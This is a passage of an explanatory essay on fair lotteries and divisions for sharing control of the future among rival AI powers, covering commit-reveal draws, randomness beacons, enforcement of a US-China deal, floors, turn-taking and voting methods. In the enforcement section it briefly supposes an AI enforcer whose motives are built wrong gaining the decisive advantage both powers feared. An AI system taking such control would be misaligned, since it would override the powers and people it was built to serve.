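4. The groups add the two numbers and keep the last two digits. A wins if the result is from 00 to 49, and B wins if it is from 50 to 99.

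If A's number is random and B can't see it before committing to its own, every result is equally likely, whatever B chooses. A group can therefore be sure of a fair result as long as it is honest itself. The random string stops the other side from calculating the fingerprints of all 100 numbers and looking for a match. For a 70–30 draw, A would win on any result from 00 to 69.

The third step is the weak point, because one group will see the other's number first. Suppose A publishes its number and B works out that it has lost. B could claim that its computers have failed and ask to start again. If the groups allow one repeat, B's chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 percent.

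Richard Cleve, another computer scientist, proved in 1986 that more elaborate exchanges of messages can't completely remove this kind of advantage. His proof applies when two parties can communicate only with each other and the honest one must still get an outcome if the other quits. In a procedure with r rounds of messages, a cheat can always shift the odds by at least a fixed fraction of 1/r. Adding rounds can still reduce the advantage.

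Two opposed groups can avoid the problem by agreeing that anyone who quits loses. Cleve's limit matters when a cheat might want either result, but here neither group wants the other to win, so neither gains by quitting. The rule works less well with three groups. Suppose A, B and C have equal chances, and if one quits, the other two draw again. If C is secretly allied with A and publishes last, it can quit whenever B is about to win, which cuts B's chance from a third to a sixth.

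The groups could also use a *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. They would agree in advance to use the number published at, say, noon on a certain day. Neither would have a secret to withhold, but both would have to trust that the operator didn't choose the number or leak it early. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute. Another beacon, drand, is run jointly by many organisations, so a cheat would have to corrupt a large number of them.

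A newer beacon, CURBy, requires less trust in its equipment. Physicists at the same US institute and the University of Colorado Boulder described it in *Nature* in 2025. They measure pairs of entangled photons at separate stations. The measurements match in ways that would be impossible if all the results had been fixed beforehand, which shows that they were unpredictable. Several organisations keep linked records of each step, so nobody can quietly change one later. In its first 40 days, the beacon completed 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. Groups using it would need to agree on what to do if it failed on the day of their draw.

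The groups could combine both methods by adding the beacon's number to their own two. If they publish their numbers before the beacon's, neither gains by quitting, because nobody knows the result yet, but a corrupt operator could choose a number that favours one side. If they publish afterwards, the operator can't do that, but the last group to publish can again see the result first and quit if it would lose. Two rivals would probably do best to publish afterwards and keep the rule that a group that quits loses.

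Someone still has to enforce that rule, and to make the loser obey when nobody has quit. Making the draw hard to rig removes only one excuse for disobedience. One group might still be able to rig it if its AI were far enough ahead to break the hash function, which is another reason to hold the draw before either group has a large lead.

### Holding a great-power division together

Forethought considers several ways to enforce a division between the United States and China. Under the test, a shareholder keeps to the deal if its chance of overturning the deal is no greater than its share plus its losses from fighting. The proposals either keep that chance low or increase those losses.

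The powers could agree to grow in proportion, so that neither gets far enough ahead to take everything. Each would watch the other and retaliate against small violations. Forethought notes that this works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single violation is decisive, and both are patient. The model is nuclear arms control, in which the SALT and START treaties relied on satellites, and in some cases inspectors, to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side's defences so that both remained vulnerable. Two AI powers might likewise each leave the other a way to disable its AI systems, an idea Dan Hendrycks and colleagues developed in 2025 as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

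Missiles are large and take years to build, but the technology that would let one side break away from an AI deal might be easy to develop in secret, as Forethought acknowledges. The other side can't punish a violation that it discovers only after the violation has become decisive.

The powers could also limit the damage from a bad deal by dividing only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years or so, then negotiating again. The signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, who didn't know how valuable the continent's resources were, provided for a review after 30 years. But both powers would race to improve their positions before the next talks, and Forethought warns that the original deal might then collapse early.

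A third approach is for each power to build AI systems that punish violations automatically. These systems might retaliate against the other side, like the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system for launching nuclear missiles after a successful attack on its leaders, but in proportion to the offence. They might also damage the power that built them if it broke the deal. The total losses from fighting must be at least half of the whole prize to deter a power that holds half the resources and is certain to win a fight. If that power had instead lost a draw for the whole prize, the losses would have to be as large as the prize to make it submit.

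Each side would need to check that the other's system worked as described, which could be as difficult as looking for secret weapons. A false alarm could also set a system off. If the chance of that were 2 percent and the system would destroy half the prize, the expected loss from false alarms would be 1 percent of the prize.

The powers could instead build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military controlled by AI systems bound to the terms of the deal. In the past, anyone who captured a world police force strong enough to restrain great powers would have gained control of everything. Forethought thinks an AI enforcer might avoid this, because its builders could in principle make its motives tamper-proof and easy to verify. But if they got those motives wrong, the enforcer itself would have the decisive advantage that both powers feared. An enforcer that worked as intended could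 enforce a lottery just as well as a division, so compliance would no longer be a reason to prefer either one.

Merging some of the powers' functions would be more gradual. The early members of the European Union combined their trade and competition policies partly to make war between them less likely. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed that rival powers develop the most advanced AI jointly, which would leave neither with a separate system to use against the other.

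Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these methods would work but is more hopeful than not. Leaders may also reject the most promising ones because they seem strange and untested. A deal can be worth signing even if it might fail. In the two-power example, an equal division is worth 3.7 points, the race is worth 2 and defeat is worth 0. Even a power that expected to be the victim of any betrayal would therefore gain by signing if the deal had more than a 54 percent chance of holding.

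### Signing before the winner emerges

All of these methods would be more reliable after years of testing, but in Forethought's model waiting reduces the surplus the two powers can expect to share. When one power's chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 percent, the minimum it will accept rises by about 3,880 units, while its rival's minimum falls by only about 98. The rival was already willing to settle for very little, so it can't make up the difference by lowering its demands.

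Drawing lots also saves less as the odds become more uneven, though for a different reason. A draw at the same odds as the race leaves each side's chances unchanged and saves only what they would have spent on competing. In Tullock's contest, that waste falls from 50 of the 100 units between equal rivals to about 2 when one of them has a 99 percent chance of winning, so the leader has little reason to sign a deal.

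An early agreement has to last longer, and its enforcers will have had less practice. The powers could sign early and add better enforcement later, but only if the first methods work until then and a power that is pulling ahead still agrees to the improvements. They could make this easier by committing in the original terms to adopt better monitoring, while each still expects to benefit from it if the other takes the lead.

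Forethought also suggests protecting people from rash early deals by letting an agreed future AI model cancel any deal that was poorly conceived, given what the parties could have known when they made it. If the deal were between two great powers, whichever had taken the lead would want to cancel, and could use its greater resources to argue that the deal had always been a mistake. The powers would need to agree on the grounds for cancellation, and on the model that would apply them, before either could tell which of them would want to cancel.

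## Arrangements that combine draws and shares

So far the groups could choose only between one draw for everything and a division with no draw. Many agreements lie between those extremes.

Aziz (2020), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation*, describes two people who want opposite things. They could toss a coin, each have their way half of the time, or, if the decision recurs, each decide it on half of the occasions. Aziz points out that these solutions are mathematically equivalent, because one-half can represent a probability, a share of time or a frequency.

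Draws and guaranteed shares aren't equivalent for everyone, because a risk-averse group prefers half the resources for certain to an even chance of getting all of them.

### Many small draws

The groups could cut the resources into equal lots, such as one galaxy each, and hold a separate draw for every lot. A group with a chance p of winning each lot wins a fraction p of them on average, however many there are, but more lots make its result more predictable. The usual measure of unpredictability is the *standard deviation*, roughly the typical distance from the average. If n draws are independent, the standard deviation of the fraction won is

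√(p(1 − p)/n).

This table shows the outcomes for a group with a 10 percent chance of winning each lot. The last column gives the guaranteed share that the group would value as much as the draws if it had square-root utility.

| Number of lots | Standard deviation of the fraction won | Chance of winning nothing | Equivalent guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 35% | 6.2% |
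| 100 | 0.03 | 0.003% | 9.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | practically zero | 10.0% |

With 100 lots, the risk that made the group dislike the lottery is almost gone. Every group will probably get something, so each also has something to lose by breaking the deal. To remove the remaining luck in how many lots each gets, ten groups could take exactly 1,000 of the 10,000 lots each, with only the choice of lots made at random. They wouldn't have to argue over particular galaxies, and they could trade afterwards.

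The formula assumes that winning one lot doesn't affect a group's chance of winning another. If a group could use its first few galaxies to seize others, the results would be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of lots, the standard deviation would never fall below 0.095, so even a million lots would be no safer than ten independent ones. The groups should therefore finish all the draws before anyone takes possession.

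The lots also need to be similar in value. If a group values the solar system as much as the other 9,999 lots together, the standard deviation of the fraction of total value the group wins is 0.15 instead of 0.003, and its result depends mostly on a single draw.

Many small draws have nearly the same drawbacks as guaranteed shares. The groups still have to live alongside one another and guard what they have. A group whose project needs 60 of the 100 units has a 50 percent chance of getting enough if it tosses one fair coin for all of them, but a less than 3 percent chance if it tosses a separate coin for each unit.

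### A floor for everyone and a draw for the rest

Another compromise is to guarantee every group a small share, or *floor*, and draw lots for the rest. With ten groups and a floor of 1 percent each, the floors take up 10 percent of the resources and the winner of the draw gets the other 90. Each group still receives 10 percent on average, but the losers get 1 percent instead of nothing.

The first two rows of this table show a group's chance of getting what it needs. The other rows show, for each arrangement, the guaranteed share that the group would value equally.

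| Type of group | One draw for everything | Floors of 1 percent, then a draw | Ten equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs 1 percent | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Needs 60 percent | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Linear utility | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Square-root utility | 1% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Squared utility | 32% | 29% | 10% |

The floors give groups with modest needs everything they want and take very little from the groups that prefer to gamble. Groups with square-root utility gain less, because they always want more and 1 percent gives them little of what they want. If all ten groups were either modest or very ambitious, they could all be happy with this arrangement.

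The floor could also go to individuals, including people no group represents. If the floor were one percent of the 200 trillion stars in Tomasik's estimate, each of 8 billion people would get 250 stars. Dividing it per person would also avoid rewarding groups for splitting up.

A floor only helps with wants that resources can satisfy. Tomasik suggests that people who mainly want to reduce suffering might need only enough computing power to work out how to do it. A small floor would give them that, but they would still object if the winner filled the other galaxies with suffering.

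A floor also gives the loser a reason to accept the result. In the earlier test for breaking a deal, where fighting reduces utility by 0.2, the loser of a draw between equal rivals gets nothing without a floor, so it fights, which is worth 0.3. If A loses and has square-root utility, a floor of 10 units is worth 0.32, so it keeps the deal. If its utility is linear, the same floor is worth only 0.1, and A needs at least 30 units to keep the deal.

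A floor that large could later tempt the winner to attack. Suppose B, also with linear utility, becomes so strong that it is certain to win a war. Attacking is worth 0.8 to it, the same as holding 80 units. If A's floor is 10 units, B already has 90 and gains nothing by attacking. If A's floor is 30, B has only 70 and attacks. A small floor is therefore safer from a dominant winner, but it would not satisfy a loser that has linear utility and is still strong. The groups could avoid this problem by waiting to draw until they had an enforcer that could hold them both to the result.

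### Taking turns

When groups take turns governing everything, the group that doesn't govern first has a later turn to wait for.

Turns of equal length are equally valuable only if each holder leaves the resources roughly as it found them. If A goes first and the holder permanently uses up a fraction k of the remaining resources in each turn, A uses k of the total in the first turn, B uses k(1 − k) in the second, and so on. If the turns continue indefinitely, A's share of all the resources is 1/(2 − k).

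| Fraction of the remaining resources used in each turn | Share of the group that goes first |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

Taking turns can therefore fall anywhere between the two pure arrangements. It is close to an equal division if each holder uses very little, and it is a lottery over control if a coin toss decides who goes first and the first holder can use everything. Impatience has the same effect as using up resources. If each turn is worth a tenth less than the one before, the first group again gets 53 percent of the total value.

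Changing the order of turns can make the shares slightly more equal. If A takes the first and fourth turns, B takes the second and third, and the pattern repeats, A's share falls from 53 to 50.3 percent when each turn uses a tenth of the remainder. A's share is still 90 percent if each turn uses nine-tenths.

A holder can make lasting changes without using many resources. It might design the AI systems that everyone relies on, or create billions of people who share its values and would object to handing over power. The groups could forbid permanent changes unless both agree, but they would need to decide which changes are permanent. Either group could then block almost any large project.

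Every handover is also a chance to break the deal, especially if the holder has become strong enough to keep control by force. Even if each handover had a 1 percent chance of failing, a series of 69 handovers would more likely than not include at least one failure.

Two Israeli coalition agreements show how taking turns in power can succeed or fail. After the 1984 election, Shimon Peres and Yitzhak Shamir agreed to serve as prime minister for about two years each, and Peres handed over to Shamir in 1986. In 2020, Benjamin Netanyahu and Benny Gantz made a similar agreement, with Netanyahu going first. Their government collapsed that December, and Gantz never got his turn. He could still run in the next election, but a group that missed its turn to govern the whole future might never have another chance.

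### The random ballot

Earlier sections considered basing the odds in a lottery over control on power, the number of groups or the number of people. The *random ballot* bases them on votes. Everyone writes down a choice, an official draws one ballot at random, and the choice on it wins. If 60 percent of people vote for A, A has a 60 percent chance of winning.

The random ballot gives voters no reason to misstate their preferences. If a voter's ballot is drawn, their first choice wins, and if it isn't, their ballot has no effect. In an ordinary election, a voter whose favourite has no real chance may do better by voting for a candidate who could win.

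In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, the philosopher Gibbard (1977) proved that very few methods ensure that voters can never gain by misreporting their preferences. If voters rank the options without ties and the rankings determine each option's chance of winning, any such method must be a random mixture of two simple kinds of method. In one kind, only a single voter's ballot counts. In the other, only two options can ever win, as when an official picks two options from a hat and holds a majority vote between them.

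When there are at least three options and the method also never chooses one that everyone ranks below some other option, it must pick one voter at random and follow that voter's ranking, although some voters may be more likely to be picked than others. If it also never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer a different lottery, a single fixed voter decides everything.

Removing the incentive to lie can rule out a compromise that both groups would much prefer to a draw. Suppose groups A and B each value their favourite future at 100 and the other's at 0, and both value a compromise at 90. The random ballot gives each group an even chance of its favourite, for an expected value of 50, and never selects the compromise. Selecting it would require asking each group how much it liked the compromise, and a group could then pretend to dislike it to get better terms.

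Gibbard called such methods unattractive and thought them badly flawed for community decisions. But honesty may matter more than he allowed when rivals don't trust each other. A risk-averse group has a reason to hide its caution in a negotiation, but not in a draw with fixed odds. The random ballot is still a lottery over control, however, so the losers get nothing and may fight.

### Fair mixtures

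*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) studies methods that share out the result more deliberately. In its model, each person either likes or dislikes each option. A method produces a *mixture*, which assigns each option a fraction so that the fractions add up to one. The fractions can be chances, shares of time or shares of a budget. A person's utility is the total fraction assigned to the options they like.

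One fairness requirement is that each of n people must like at least 1/n of the mixture. A stronger requirement applies to groups: if 10 percent of the people have identical tastes, they must like at least 10 percent of the mixture. A theorem shows that no method can guarantee each person 1/n, leave nobody with a reason to lie, and always avoid waste, meaning that no other mixture would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

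Suppose three groups have to choose how to use distant planets. The first likes both wilderness and cities, the second likes only cities, and the third likes only monasteries. This table compares three methods from Aziz and colleagues.

| Method | Cities | Monasteries | First and second groups get | Third group gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group directs a third of the planets to the most popular option it likes | 67% | 33% | 67% | 33% |
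| Make the worst-off group as well off as possible | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Maximise the product of the groups' utilities | 67% | 33% | 67% | 33% |

None of the methods wastes planets on wilderness, because cities please the first group just as much and also please the second. Only the method in the first row, a variant of the random ballot, never rewards lying, but it can be wasteful in larger examples.

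The method in the second row avoids waste but can reward lying. The first group likes both wilderness and cities, and it gets 50 percent if it says so. If it claims to like only wilderness, the method gives a third of the planets to each option, and the group gets 67 percent. The others could deter this by keeping a group out of anything it claims to dislike. The first group could then use only the wilderness planets and would get 33 percent. The method also treats a million people with identical tastes like a single person.

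The product method is the Nash bargaining solution with a starting point of zero. It avoids waste and gives large groups the strongest protection, but people can sometimes gain by lying even if the others can exclude them.

These methods give minorities a definite portion and let groups with overlapping tastes save resources. People must still choose between chances and shares, because the model measures each person's utility by the total fraction that goes to options the person likes, which makes everyone indifferent to risk. Aziz considers the approach especially useful for sharing time and budgets, because many people dislike making important decisions by coin toss.

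### A draw held in reserve

Groups can also use a lottery as a threat. They agree to draw lots if their talks fail, and then try to find an arrangement that everyone prefers to the draw.

In *Some chance for consensus* (2010), Heitzig and Simmons turned this idea into a voting method. Each voter secretly fills in two ballots, one naming an option they would accept as a consensus and the other naming their favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, an official draws one of the favourite ballots at random, and the option it names wins.

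In their example, ten people choose between A, B and a compromise, C. Six favour A and four favour B, and everyone likes C almost as much as their favourite. Suppose each voter values their favourite at 100, C at 80 and the other side's favourite at 0.

| What happens if there is no consensus | Worth to each of the six | Worth to each of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | 100 | 0 | The six block C and get A |
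| A random ballot decides | 60 | 40 | Everyone accepts C, worth 80 |

The six have no reason to compromise if they get A whenever talks fail. The random ballot gives them a 40 percent chance of ending up with B, so they prefer C. The four also prefer C, because the ballot gives them a 60 percent chance of ending up with A, so no draw takes place. Heitzig and Simmons prove that if everyone prefers some option to the draw, voters can agree on such an option and no coalition will have a reason to back out.

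The threat of a draw only works if voters prefer the compromise to the draw. If the six valued C at 55, they would prefer the draw. A single voter who enjoys the gamble can also force a draw, because the method requires unanimity.

Groups A and B could use this method to choose between the two pure arrangements. The consensus option would be 50 units each, and the alternative would be a fair coin toss for all 100. They will choose the division if both have square-root utility, and let the draw go ahead if both have squared utility. Nobody has to know the groups' attitudes to risk in advance.

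If the groups can bargain over the size of the shares, the group that fears the draw more will do worse, just as it would if the alternative were a race.

If the talks fail, a fair draw avoids the waste and danger of a race, provided both groups believe the loser would accept the result. If they expect the loser to fight, the alternative to a deal is still war, and each group will bargain according to how well it would fare in it.

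### Draws between moral views

Philosophers have used the same idea for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. In Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's version, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so a minority theory's delegates always have some influence to trade. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt treat the theories as parties to a Nash bargain, and one fallback they consider if bargaining fails is to choose at random which theory decides.

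Bostrom added a trick to avoid the drawbacks of real randomness. The delegates bargain as though the result will be random, but the parliament then does whatever gets the most votes. This can work for imaginary delegates, because the person imagining them decides what they believe. Members of a real group would soon notice that the majority always won, and the majority would stop compromising.

### How often the draw would take place

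A consensus that requires everyone to agree is fragile when there are many voters. In *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) propose a method called MaxParC that also works with partial agreement. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means that the voter will approve the option as long as fewer than 30 percent of voters don't approve it. An official works out who approves what, then draws a ballot at random. Of the options that voter approves, the one approved by the most voters overall wins.

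Suppose three groups have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the votes. The two larger groups both value some joint plan at 80 out of 100, while the smallest group dislikes it. A plain random ballot is worth 50 to the largest group and 30 to the next. With MaxParC, these two can combine their chances to give the joint plan an 80 percent chance, which is worth 64 to each of them. The smallest group keeps its 20 percent chance. Neither of the larger groups can gain by withdrawing its support, because the other's support depends on it.

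Heitzig and colleagues simulated almost 3 million group decisions with many patterns of preferences, and chance still played a large part in the outcomes. MaxParC produced a certain winner only about 19 percent of the time, and on average the most likely option had a 69 percent chance of winning. A similar method that maximises a product of utilities produced a certain winner about 11 percent of the time. So groups that agree to keep a draw in reserve should expect that they may have to hold it, unless they already know of a compromise that everyone likes.

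In an online experiment, 616 people made group decisions about how to divide money, first by plurality voting and then by MaxParC. Their average earnings were nearly the same under both. When they could choose between the two, 32 percent chose MaxParC, and people whose interests usually matched the majority's were more likely to choose plurality voting. Groups that expect to win control of the future might be just as reluctant to give up their advantage.

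Heitzig and colleagues recommend their methods for frequent group decisions that aren't momentous. A minority can then expect to win some of the time, and each loss does limited harm. A single decision about who controls the long-run future has neither advantage.

### Quantum draws

A lottery decided by a quantum measurement could also be a kind of division if the *many-worlds interpretation* of quantum mechanics is correct. This interpretation, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, holds that every possible result of a quantum measurement happens, each in a separate branch of reality. Each branch has a weight equal to what physicists would normally call its probability. If A and B let a quantum measurement with even odds decide who governs, A would govern in branches with half the total weight and B in the rest.

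Someone who cares about all the branches might therefore see no overall loser. A group that wanted only for its kind of civilisation to exist somewhere would be sure to get its wish. Even something that can't be divided within one world, such as a throne, would be divided between branches.

The most basic objection is that physicists and philosophers disagree about whether the other branches exist. If the other branches don't exist, a quantum draw is an ordinary lottery.

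Even if the other branches do exist, a risk-averse group may find a quantum draw no more attractive than an ordinary one. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace have argued that a rational person in a branching world should average over branches by weight, exactly as others average over chances. A group that prefers an equal division to an ordinary draw would then also prefer the division to a quantum draw. The quantum draw is as good as a division only for a group that adds up its resources across all branches before judging how much they are worth. Such a group might have little reason to worry about risk anyway, because other quantum events would already have created branches in which it did well.

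The people in each branch would also have to live with one result. The losing group couldn't trade with its counterparts that won in other branches or move there, and knowing that they exist might not console it much. It would have the same reason to fight as the loser of any other draw. If one of the groups would build a region of torture, a quantum draw would guarantee that this group governed some branches, whereas an ordinary draw would leave a chance that the torture never happened anywhere.
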